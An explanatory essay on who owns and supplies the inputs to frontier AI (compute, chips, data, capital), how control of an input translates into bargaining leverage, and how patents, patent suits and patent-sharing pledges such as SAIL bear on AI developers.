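# Intellectual property, alliances and influence over frontier AI

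## What frontier AI is built from, and who builds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models. Many other companies and several governments own patents, shares, data centres, chips, machines that print chips, or refined metals that the builders need or want. Some have spent tens of billions of dollars on these holdings. Whether a holding gives its owner any say over the technology depends first on what goes into a frontier model and who can supply it.

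### Making a model

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Engineers train the model by giving it examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the targets, and using an algorithm to adjust the weights to reduce the error.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development as running from collecting and cleaning data, through two rounds of training, to release and later updates. In the first round, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in billions or trillions of examples, mostly text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal about the world but makes a poor assistant.

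The second round, post-training, turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples, such as medical images or well-written answers, and then apply reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes people judge the outputs by ranking several answers to the same question. For mathematics and programming, a computer can check the results, which makes the process much cheaper to repeat. In 2025 a growing share of the improvement in leading models came from post-training and from giving models more time to reason before they answer.

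After release, the developer has to run the model for its users, which is called inference. Answering each question uses chips, and a model that reasons at length uses them for longer. The developer therefore still needs computing power long after training ends, and needs more as use of the model grows.

### The inputs

In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, named three requirements for serving its customers: "compute, distribution, and capital". The list accompanied a $110 billion investment by Amazon, the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, so it leans towards what such investors can provide. OpenAI also needs data, algorithms and skilled staff.

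Compute is the computing power that trains and runs models. One sign of its importance is a document that a large cloud company gave to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) quotes the document's statement that the quality of results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources". The company sells compute, and the remark dates from 2024 at the latest, before the shift towards longer reasoning. That shift changed where developers use compute more than how much they need.

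Developers get training data from the open web, from publishers who sell licences, and from services they run themselves. Meta, for example, has trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 was trained on over 15 trillion tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), which FTC staff equated to roughly 112 million novels. Post-training needs far less data, but that data is more expensive because people have to write or rank much of it. A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a shortcut known as distillation.

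Algorithms are the methods used to build a model: the network's design, the recipe for training it, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. Some of these methods are public, such as the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most leading models still use. Most newer recipes are not public, and outsiders know little about how the most advanced models are made. Staff devise these methods and get them to work, and much of what they know is never written down.

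Money buys the other inputs. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. In April 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, said models then in training cost closer to $1 billion each, and he expected that to rise to $5 to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Commitments to buy compute in later years are larger still. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated from the company's stock-market filing that it had $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. He expected it to need more.

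The last input is a way to reach users. OpenAI reaches many of its customers directly through ChatGPT, and Google can put its models into products that people already use. Anthropic relies more on other companies' marketplaces. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through those run by cloud providers, the companies that rent out compute.

### From the model down to the mine

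Each of these inputs has a supply chain, and the one for compute is long. The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*) traced it from the finished model to the raw minerals, and the order here mostly follows that account.

The model runs in the cloud, on data-centre servers that a cloud provider owns and rents to customers. The largest providers are Amazon (AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google (Google Cloud).

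The servers contain AI chips, which carry out a huge number of calculations at the same time. Nvidia is the dominant designer and AMD its best-known rival. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design their own chips, which in early 2025 customers could rent through the cloud but not buy. Software also ties developers to particular chips. Millions of programmers write code for Nvidia's processors on CUDA, a platform that works only with Nvidia's hardware.

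An AI chip needs data to reach it quickly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside it. Only SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron supply this memory.

Packaging joins processor and memory into a single working unit. TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, does nearly all of the advanced kind.

Fabrication, the step before packaging, builds the processor's circuits on a disc of silicon. TSMC leads here too, because Nvidia and AMD design chips but own no factories to make them.

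To draw circuits that fine, a factory needs lithography machines that print the pattern with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them.

Chips, power lines and cooling equipment are made from minerals such as gallium, rare earths, graphite, copper and cobalt. China refines most of the world's supply of several of these and produces almost all raw gallium, which factories recover as a by-product of processing aluminium ore.

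Data centres run on electricity, and no company is known for supplying it in the way ASML is known for lithography. The difficulty is time, because a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid.

### The developers and their owners

In December 2026 the strongest models on public sale come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their ownership differs a good deal.

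Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is part of Google, which is owned by Alphabet. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million. No other leading Western developer controls as much of the AI supply chain, since Google also runs one of the three big clouds and designs its own AI chips, the TPUs, though it depends on outside factories to make them.

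Anthropic, which makes Claude, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion. Amazon held 14.6% after the sale and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, and none of those shares carries a vote. The seven co-founders control Anthropic through a special share that a company of theirs holds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) put that company's expected voting power at 50.1%. If enough of the founders leave, control passes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to guard its public mission. In a separate private sale at the same price, the buyers were companies from across the supply chain, namely Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Micron, TSMC, and Broadcom, which helps other companies design chips.

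OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory, and a nonprofit still controls it. The OpenAI Foundation's equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation held 26% of the business after a restructuring in October 2025, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Microsoft, the first large corporate backer, held about 27% after the same restructuring and 24% by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion and expected this to give it a stake of about 13%, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). Amazon holds roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times figure repeated in Insider Monkey's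 *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Nvidia invested $30 billion in the February 2026 round.

So Amazon and Microsoft, like Google, rent out compute, design chips and sell their own AI models while holding shares in companies that compete with those models. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) described such stakes as hedges on the investors' own AI work. He also suspected that the investors stop short of controlling stakes only because anything larger would raise red flags. The first point is easy to accept, since a company that owns part of its rival gains something whichever of them succeeds, but the second is a guess about motives.

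Two other American developers rely on a parent company's money. Meta, the owner of Facebook, pays for its models largely from advertising revenue, and its founder Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. xAI, which makes Grok, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX also supplies Anthropic, a competitor of xAI. In a funding announcement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean state investor, Anthropic lists SpaceX's Colossus data centres among its sources of compute, along with Amazon and Google.

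Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, in Paris, whose investors include Microsoft and ASML. In China the main developers include Alibaba, an e-commerce group with a large cloud business, which makes the Qwen models; DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi and has Alibaba as an investor. Akimitsu, using data from the research group Epoch AI, attributes 147 of the 164 frontier models of 2025 to American and Chinese organisations. That count uses a broad definition of the frontier, but a stricter one would hardly reduce the two countries' dominance.

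### Open weights and the legal forms

Most Chinese developers release their best-known models with open weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs closed. Anyone may download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Users of a closed model send their questions to servers run by the developer or a cloud provider, and never see the weights. FTC staff describe openness as a spectrum, because a developer may publish the weights but withhold the training data, or attach legal conditions to using the weights. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than with a closed model. Running a large open-weight model still takes a lot of compute, so users who no longer depend on the developer still need chips.

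Legal conditions on AI take four main forms. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years from the application, and in exchange the owner must publish how the invention works.

Copyright protects a particular text, image or piece of code against copying, but not the idea or method behind it, so a rival may write new code that does the same job.

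A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only as long as its owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret. The owner can sue someone who stole it or broke a promise to keep it confidential, but has no claim against a competitor who worked it out independently.

A contract generally binds only the parties who agree to it. A licence, usually part of a contract, permits something that one of the other rights would forbid, and the owner can attach conditions. A developer can use all four forms of protection for one product: a patent on a training technique, copyright in the software, secrecy for the weights, and terms of service for every customer who signs up.

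## What influence means, and when control of an input gives it

The owner of a patent, a data centre or a gallium refinery can let others use it or refuse. This power to grant or refuse something others want is control, and it can rest on law or physical possession. Control alone does not give anyone influence over AI.

The holder also needs leverage, which is what it can extract from others because they would lose more by going without the input than by giving in. A company that owns a patent no developer wants has control but no leverage. Influence is an actual change in who builds frontier AI, how they build it, how fast, or who profits. A supplier with a lot of leverage may never ask for such a change. Debaere (2025), in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade and the New Geoeconomics*, similarly describes government influence as the use of economic strength to get foreign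 entities to do what they otherwise would not.

If a developer was going to publish its safety tests anyway, a cloud provider that insists on publication has not influenced that decision. Nobody can observe what the developer would have done without the provider's demand, so influence is harder to prove than control, which often appears in a share register or a patent office's records.

The holder of an input can influence four things. It can affect who is able to build a frontier model, for instance by refusing to sell chips to a newcomer. It can affect how fast a developer moves, by delivering the chips a year late. It can affect how a developer builds its model and what safeguards it adds, for instance by supplying only developers that accept outside testing. Or it can affect only who profits. For example, an engineer might patent a way of cooling servers and license it to a developer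 for $1 million a year. A developer that spends billions would pay the fee and train the same model, on the same day and with the same tests, as it would have without the patent.

Shares can work the same way. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) separates the right to decide how an asset is used from the right to the profits it earns. The two often go together, but a firm that only wants part of another's profits can get them by contract. Some shareholders have more than a claim on profits. Microsoft, for example, has also supplied OpenAI with compute.

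### What a refusal is worth

How much a holder can get from a deal depends on each side's fallback, meaning what it would have without one. Suppose a developer would earn 100 using a supplier's input, before paying the supplier, or 60 using the best substitute, after paying for it. The supplier could sell its input to someone else for 25. Together they would have 60 + 25 = 85 without a deal and 100 with one, so a deal adds 15. If they split that equally, the supplier gets 25 + 7.5 = 32.5 and the developer keeps 60 + 7.5 = 67.5.

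If there is no substitute, the developer earns nothing without the input. The gain becomes 100 − 25 = 75, and an equal split pays the supplier 25 + 37.5 = 62.5. The input does the same job as before, but its price has nearly doubled because the developer has no alternative.

If the developer earns V with the input, and without a deal the developer would get d and the supplier s, the gain from a deal is V − d − s. If they split that gain equally, the supplier receives s + (V − d − s)/2.

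The supplier can also take its share as changes in the developer's conduct. Suppose it accepts a payment of 25 and asks the developer to delay a release or accept outside testing. The developer has 75 left after the payment. If its fallback is worth 60, it will accept any condition that costs it up to 15. If it has no substitute for the input, that limit rises to 75.

A supplier can use its share of the gain from a deal to get a higher price or to get conditions on the developer's conduct. If the supplier facing a developer with a substitute insists on a condition that costs the developer 10, only 5 is left to share, and an equal split pays the supplier 27.5 instead of 32.5. So a supplier that wants the highest price has less room to ask for safeguards. A supplier that charges only 25 can also more credibly threaten to walk away, because another buyer would pay it the same, while one that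 collects 62.5 would lose 37.5 by walking away. A supplier that accepted less than 25 would be paying for the conduct, which anyone with money can do without controlling an input.

### States, bottlenecks and owners

Albert Hirschman applied this reasoning to states in his 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. As Akimitsu summarises it, a large state steers its trade towards smaller partners, which come to depend on it far more than it depends on them, and then exploits that dependence. This lowers the partners' fallback. Hirschman also described a "supply effect", which improves a state's own fallback. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, describes this as using trade to stockpile resources and shift business to reliable partners. He sees it today in stockpiles of rare earths and in countries' efforts to make more of their own semiconductors.

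Hirschman was writing when international financial markets were inactive. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) starts from the networks that have since grown up in finance, communications and manufacturing. Businesses tend to join whichever network already has the most members, so a few central points, or hubs, end up carrying most of the traffic. SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions, connected about 11,000 institutions by 2016. A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state can do this without being the victim's main trading partner. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network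 to gain a bargaining advantage, or leverage.

Firms have their own reasons to refuse. Rey and Tirole's *A Primer on Foreclosure* (2006) studies a firm that uses its dominance of one market, the bottleneck, to restrict output in another. It calls an input essential if users who are refused it cannot cheaply duplicate it. In 1912, the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of railway companies that owned a key bridge over the Mississippi at St Louis and kept competitors off it.

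Chicago School economists doubted that such an owner gains by excluding people. They argued that a single final market yields only one monopoly profit, and the owner can collect all of it through the price of the input. Rey and Tirole reply that the owner often can't collect it all, because buyers don't believe its promise to stop selling.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the price of a product is 12 minus the number of units on sale, and production costs nothing. The industry earns the most, 36, by selling 6 units at 6 each. The bottleneck owner offers two manufacturers enough input for 3 units each, at 18 apiece. Once one has signed, the owner and the second manufacturer earn the most together if the second makes 4.5 units instead of 3. The price then drops to 4.5, and the first manufacturer gets 13.5 in sales for the 18 it paid. Manufacturers expect this and won't pay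 18. With secret contracts, the owner supplies each manufacturer with enough input for 4 units, the product sells at 4, and the owner earns 32. If it deals with only one manufacturer, it earns the full 36. An input owner with no views on the technology may therefore decide who can build it in order to earn more.

Ownership also matters when a contract leaves something out. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, give the example of a publisher that orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and then wants more. If the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print more, and can charge a higher price because they can refuse. On their account, ownership is the right to decide everything the contract leaves open. If a contract for compute fixed the number of chips and the price but not who gets priority in a shortage,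 the owner of the data centre would decide.

Hart and Moore show that ownership can affect people before anyone makes a threat, because people who will later need access to an asset have a reason to suit its owner now. In their example, a chef on a yacht can learn a cuisine at a cost to himself of 100, and a rich customer would value the resulting service at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to share the 240 with both the skipper and the customer. He expects to get 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can replace the skipper and has to share only with the customer. He then expects 120, so he learns it.

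Grossman and Hart stress that a buyer that takes control away from a supplier's manager also weakens that manager's reasons to invest effort, and the damage can outweigh the benefit. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership*, a paper from Copenhagen Business School, argues that Grossman, Hart and their successors implicitly assume perfect enforcement of control rights. In practice, measuring and policing the use of an asset costs money, so others can capture part of its value and full ownership is rarely possible. The owner of a data centre, for instance, may find it hard to know what a customer's chips are computing.

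### Five conditions for leverage

Together these ideas give an argument from control to influence with five premises, one for each condition that leverage requires:

1. The developer needs the input.
2. It cannot get a substitute in time.
3. The holder can withhold the input.
4. The holder can bear the cost of withholding it.
5. The holder can tie the supply to some conduct, and can check that conduct.

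Any of the five premises can be false, but if all are true, the developer will accept any condition that leaves it better off than going without the input. The holder then gets influence if it asks for something the developer would not have done anyway.

**Need.** Akimitsu argues that a cheap input can still matter, because for many inputs far up the supply chain the danger is losing the supply, while a higher price barely changes the cost of the finished product. If a metal makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a tenfold price rise adds less than 1%, but a factory with none of the metal may have to stop. Gallium is the usual example. There is more reason to doubt that a cheap input matters when engineers can redesign the product to use less of it.

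Leverage over an input encourages the people who depend on it to look for a substitute. Banks built SWIFT in the 1970s because they worried about depending on a messaging system that the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was promoting. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications infrastructure of international trade, and Germany tried to develop wireless to get around British control of undersea cables. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected such imbalances to shrink over time as rivals filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman disagree, at least for the short and medium term, because everyone who joins an established network makes it harder to leave. Both views can be right about frontier AI. Rivals may eventually provide a substitute, but one that takes three years to arrive comes too late for a developer that has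 to release a new model within months.

**Power to withhold.** The owner of an input may be unable to refuse it to others. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT with the internet. The United States and its allies had the authority and institutions to cut others off from financial messages. On the internet, the United States could make American companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions for shutting other countries out. Regulators may also take away the right to refuse, especially when the input is essential. SWIFT once rejected La Poste, the French postal service, because it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly, and SWIFT had to open up access. Rey and Tirole think courts are unlikely to force a patent owner to license, which would make patents safer in this respect.

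Withholding an input costs its holder revenue, so a holder that needs the sale cannot credibly threaten to refuse it. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models this for an AI company that sells other firms access to its model and also has its own application that competes with theirs. The company can give those firms slower service or fewer features, which wins it some of their customers but loses it fees when firms leave. In this analysis, it degrades service only if the extra profit exceeds the lost fees, so high fees and the ability to switch suppliers both protect the rivals. The analysis assumes a single supplier, but three large ones were selling to businesses in April 2026, and Besanson expects software that routes requests among suppliers to weaken the incentive further. Lost revenue constrains a government less when it orders a company to stop selling, because most of the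 loss falls on the company.

A condition on a developer's conduct cannot be enforced if nobody can check whether the developer meets it. Buying the developer does not necessarily make checking easier. Grossman and Hart assume that an owner can audit a subsidiary no better than a customer could audit a separate company, unless the contract left the right to audit unspecified. Farrell and Newman's hubs do provide information, but only about what passes through them. A cloud provider can count the hours of computing that a developer uses, but it has a much harder time finding out whether the developer's safety team had enough time to do its work.

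A flat refusal to supply an input doesn't depend on this last condition. To keep somebody out or slow them down, the holder has to stop the input from reaching them through a third party, but it doesn't have to monitor their conduct. Control of inputs is therefore better suited to changing who builds frontier AI, and how fast, than how they build it.

### Two test cases

Suppose a data centre cannot run without cooling water, and ten utilities can each deliver it tomorrow at a price of 1. The developer earns 100 with water and nothing without it. If one utility refuses, the developer pays another and keeps 99, and the first utility can sell its water elsewhere for 1. The gain from dealing with that utility is therefore 100 − 99 − 1 = 0, so it gets 1 and can impose no conditions, even though the developer would give up almost all of the 100 rather than go without water.

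Farrell and Newman exclude goods like this from their theory because markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure have no hub to control. The answer changes if one government has authority over all ten utilities, because the developer's fallback then drops from 99 to 0, or if the data centre is connected to only one water main.

In the other case, a single supplier makes a special chip that only one developer can use. The developer earns 100 with the chip and nothing without it, so an equal split of the gain gives each side 50. The developer can threaten to stop buying, which would leave the supplier with nothing, and can use that threat to demand a lower price or a different design. The supplier may therefore be unable to impose a condition that costs the developer nearly 100, even if it takes no money for the chip. Although the supplier controls an essential input that nobody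 else makes, it can't easily afford to withhold it.

The result then depends on who can hold out longer. A developer with a year's stock of chips has the advantage over a supplier that has to pay wages every month. If another customer would pay 40 for the chips, the supplier could survive a breakdown in talks, and an equal split of the remaining 60 would give it 40 + 30 = 70.

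## Patents on AI methods

Patents are the most visible form of control over AI techniques because patent offices publish them. A patent's description explains the invention well enough for a competent engineer to reproduce it, and its numbered claims define what the owner can stop others from doing. To infringe a claim, someone normally has to do everything in it. A developer who uses only four of a claim's five steps does not infringe, though courts sometimes treat a trivial substitute for the missing step as equivalent.

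Some patent claims on AI cover what a product does. The patent law professor Dennis Crouch cites an OpenAI application for a system that takes a text and a user's instruction, then has a language model replace part of the text. Other claims cover how to make a model. Google DeepMind applied for a patent on a method for training one network on several tasks in turn. Networks tend to lose the first skill while they learn the second, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The method estimates how much each weight matters to the first task and limits changes to the important ones during training on the second.

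The owner of a patent can sue infringers for money and sometimes for a court order to stop. It can also license the patent, sell it, trade it for access to someone else's, or leave it unused. Owning a patent doesn't entitle a company to use its own invention, since another company may hold a patent on some part of it. A patent applies only in the country or region that granted it, so an American patent on a training method does not generally cover a training run in Japan.

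### Who holds them

The makers of the strongest AI models do not own the most generative AI patents. *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counts patent families in generative AI, which produces text, images or code. A family is all the filings for one invention. SoftBank came first, with 2,985 families published between 2014 and 2025. It has a subsidiary that trains a Japanese language model, but it has never built a frontier model. The Chinese companies Tencent, Ping An and Baidu also rank near the top. State Grid, China's electricity utility, had 1,144 families, slightly more than Google's parent Alphabet, with 1,083. OpenAI had 35 patent filings in total in late 2025.

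American applications show a similar pattern. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate*, using data from the patent analysts IFI Claims, lists 682 AI applications in the United States in 2025 for Samsung, 671 for Google and 585 for Microsoft. OpenAI filed 27, Anthropic seven, and DeepSeek and xAI none. Google is both a leading developer and a leading patent owner, but Anthropic reached the frontier with hardly any patents, and Samsung has not reached it despite having hundreds.

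These counts are also a poor measure of what a patent owner could block. Chinese applicants account for most of the world's generative AI patents and usually file only at home. WIPO found that only about 9% of the patent families published in 2025 appeared in two or more jurisdictions. A company with a thousand patents in force only in China cannot use them to block a developer that trains and sells its models in America.

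The counts are also out of date, because patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing. SoftBank filed virtually all of its families in 2023, and they were published in 2025. A count made in early 2026 would miss most of what companies filed in 2025, so the low figures for OpenAI and Anthropic may partly reflect how small both companies were a few years ago. Published families also include applications that have not been granted, and some never will be.

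Finally, counting patents treats a patent on a button the same as one on a training method. WIPO describes OpenAI's patents as covering product features such as text editing and image generation, not the basic design of its models. Patent analysts at PatentVest searched OpenAI's portfolio for patents on architecture, pretraining or alignment (making a model behave as intended) and found none. They did find a patent whose claims include the automatic 50% discount OpenAI gives customers who resend the same input. WIPO infers that OpenAI relies mainly on secrecy and speed.

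### What stands between a patent and a court order

The owner of a patent on a widely used training method faces several obstacles to stopping a developer from using it. In the United States, the first is whether the method qualifies for a patent. American law excludes abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas. Under a test the Supreme Court set out in 2014, a court asks whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether the claim adds something inventive beyond that idea. Many AI patents are vulnerable to challenge under this test because machine learning is mathematics run on computers.

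Recentive Analytics sued the broadcaster Fox over patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to choose which programmes to show in which local markets. In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ruled against Recentive. It held that applying established machine learning methods to a new kind of data does not qualify for a patent, but left room for patents on improvements to machine learning itself. In December the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* reports.

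DeepMind's application on catastrophic forgetting is an improvement of that kind, but an appeal board at the US Patent and Trademark Office rejected it in March 2025 as a mathematical algorithm on generic computers. In September a review panel led by the office's director overturned that rejection because the method improved how the model itself operated. The panel left in place the board's separate finding that DeepMind's claims were obvious. The decision, *Ex parte Desjardins*, became binding precedent within the office in November. According to *Post-Grant Patent Updates* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the director criticised the board for treating nearly all machine learning as an unpatentable algorithm. The director argued that examiners should limit patents mainly by asking whether an invention is new, non-obvious and properly described.

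The two rulings are reasonably consistent, since DeepMind had claimed an improvement to the learning method and Recentive had not. But the Patent Office's precedents do not bind the courts, so although *Desjardins* makes it easier to get a patent on a training method, the owner may still lose before a judge who follows *Recentive*. Quinn Emanuel treats how the two rulings relate as unsettled. Challenging a patent's eligibility remains a strong defence. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a federal court in California dismissed MITII's suit against OpenAI over patents on turning text into video. The court held that the patents covered an abstract idea and added no inventive concept. The order, which PatSnap reproduces, dismissed the case with prejudice, so MITII cannot refile the same claims.

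A patent also has to cover something new, and AI researchers publish a great deal. Once a method is public, nobody else can validly patent it, and small variations on it may fail as obvious. For example, the transformer is built around attention, which lets a network weigh how much each part of a text bears on every other part. But Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had already published a version of attention for machine translation in 2014, so anyone who filed for a patent on it after that has to show what their version added.

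Infringement can also be very hard to detect. Developers train their models in data centres that outsiders cannot enter, and little can be learned from the finished model about how it was trained. The owner of a patent on network design can at least download an open-weight model and inspect it, but the owner of a patent on a training method mostly depends on what the developer publishes or what former employees disclose. In an American lawsuit the owner can demand internal documents, but only after persuading the court that it has a plausible case. Patenting a training method therefore means publishing it to rivals who can use it undetected, which is a good reason to keep it secret.

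A patent owner that makes its own products must also expect a rival it sues to countersue. Microsoft had 865 generative AI patent families by WIPO's count, IBM 821 and Nvidia 497, and each has many more patents on other parts of computing. If Google blocked one of Microsoft's products, Microsoft could look for patents of its own that Google's search engine, cloud or phones infringe. This risk affects the fourth of the five conditions, that the holder can withstand the consequences of withholding. A company that only owns patents has no products to target, so the threat does not work on it.

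### Suits by outsiders

The known patent suits against OpenAI and Anthropic over their models come mostly from owners of that kind. The University of Tennessee Research Foundation, a nonprofit that licenses the university's inventions, sued Anthropic in Delaware in July 2026. It claimed that Anthropic's systems infringed two patents on machine learning inspired by neuroscience, and asked for money and an order to stop the infringement (Brittain, *Anthropic sued for infringing neural network technology patents*, Reuters). In October, Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the patents do not cover Claude (Lidgett, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks To Dodge AI Patent Suit From U. of Tenn*).

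In August, Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI in Texas over five patents on search, recommendation and text generation, some of which trace back to filings in 2011. It asked for royalties and an order to stop the alleged infringement. The complaint, as described in IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*, shows how these cases are shaped by what a patent holder can detect. Many Worlds targets ChatGPT's memory, its shopping research and the file search that OpenAI sells to programmers. It relies on controls that OpenAI documents for customers, such as the setting for how randomly the model chooses the next word. Hardly any of this concerns how OpenAI trained the model. An order covering these features might force OpenAI to remove or redesign them, but OpenAI could go on training its next model.

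The broadest claims came in November, when Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies sued OpenAI and Anthropic in Delaware over five patents from two computer scientists, Steven Flinn and Naomi Moneypenny, who had filed for machine learning patents in 2015 and 2016. Reuters' *Anthropic et OpenAI poursuivis en justice pour violation présumée des brevets d'inventeurs* reports that the company wants damages and says OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on capabilities in its patents, including reasoning, memory and coding. *OpenAI Sued Over AI Attention Patent Infringement Claims* (Weld, 2026) describes the patents as covering attention. A valid patent on attention in general would constrain developers more than one on file search, because almost every leading model depends on attention and no developer could replace it quickly. That breadth also makes the patents easier to challenge,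 since OpenAI and Anthropic will probably cite the 2014 work on translation.

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have stopped anyone from training or offering a frontier model because of a patent. There are no reported rulings on the merits of the Tennessee, Many Worlds or Flinn claims, and OpenAI won the MITII case. But patent owners have rarely sued (Reuters thought the Tennessee suit was the first patent case against Anthropic), so these cases are little evidence of how often such suits would fail.

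### Google and the transformer

Google comes closest to owning a method that every developer needs. It filed its first patent application on the transformer in May 2017, a few weeks before its researchers published the design. The US patent, granted in October 2019, should last until 2038. A developer that had to abandon the design would lose years of engineering work. The first two conditions for leverage, a needed input and no timely substitute, therefore look easy to meet.

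It is less clear that Google could stop others from using the design. The main claim of the 2019 patent covers a network with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The models behind ChatGPT descend from a version with only a decoder. Google later patented decoder-only networks too, but no court has ruled on how much of a modern model either patent covers or whether either would survive an eligibility challenge. By the time Google received the first patent, rivals had been building on the published design for two years, and OpenAI had released GPT-2.

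Winning a patent suit against Anthropic would also badly hurt Google. Its stake in Anthropic was worth about $200 billion at November's share price, and Anthropic rents Google's compute. A suit against OpenAI would threaten Microsoft's investment in the company, and Microsoft has many patents it could use to countersue.

Google's general habits are consistent with this. It is one of eight companies that funded the Open Invention Network, whose members let each other use their patents in Linux and other open-source software. The Open Invention Network (2026) puts its membership at more than 4,000 companies with over three million patents. That agreement covers only listed software packages and does not stop Google from asserting patents against other people's transformers. Google has not given a detailed public reason for its restraint, so all this is inference, and any private licence talks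 would not be publicly known. Anthropic and OpenAI grew into Google's strongest competitors using a design that Google had patented.

### Promises not to sue

In February 2025 OpenAI pledged to "only use our patents defensively" (*Our approach to patents*, 2025). The pledge lapses for anyone who threatens or starts a claim against OpenAI, helps someone else to do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". Crouch points out that the pledge does not define "defensively" or "harm", which leaves OpenAI a lot of room to interpret them. It might argue, for example, that a rival had harmed it by copying its products. He contrasts it with IBM's irrevocable 2005 pledge, which named 500 patents that open-source programmers could use. He thinks OpenAI had little to give up, because its patents were few and weak.

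Some of OpenAI's rivals have made a firmer commitment. In April 2026 Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the drug company Genentech launched the Shared AI License Foundation, or SAIL. The other first participants were eBay, TD Bank, Block and Figma. Members pay $25,000 a year and license their relevant patents to one another without royalties. Canon joined later, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Defensive IP*. Fujitsu was the newest of 11 members by late November, according to Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026).

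The licence covers foundation models, which the agreement defines as models that learn from broad data at scale, can adapt to many different tasks, and support particular applications without complete retraining. It also covers software made mainly for training or testing such models, connecting them to other programs, or keeping them safe and under control. A member that patents a safety technique for foundation models therefore has to share it with the others for free. The licence does not cover hardware, user interfaces, end-user applications or versions for a particular field. Members do not have to share weights, data or trade secrets.

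In its launch statement, the Shared AI License Foundation (2026) said its members had filed or acquired more than 33,000 patent families since 2019. That figure seems to include all their patents, only a small share of which concern foundation models. Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, used LexisNexis data to estimate that about 4.3% of IBM's portfolio and 3% of Microsoft's would qualify. Together, these two companies supply about 92% of the qualifying patents, while Anthropic supplies only 0.3%. Anthropic thus gained protection from two very large portfolios in exchange for a handful of patents, which may be why a company that seldom files for patents wanted to join.

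SAIL's membership terms make it hard for a member to use its patents against other members later. Its patents stay licensed to them even after it leaves or sells the patents, but it can lose its own licence to theirs. Mondaq's *SAIL Membership Agreement Explained* sets out the main cases. A member that sues another over its foundation models, or helps an outsider do so, can lose its licence 30 days after receiving notice, while its own patents remain available to the rest. A member placed on a US government list of restricted parties loses its licence at once if keeping it would break export law, which gives the US government a little leverage over foreign members.

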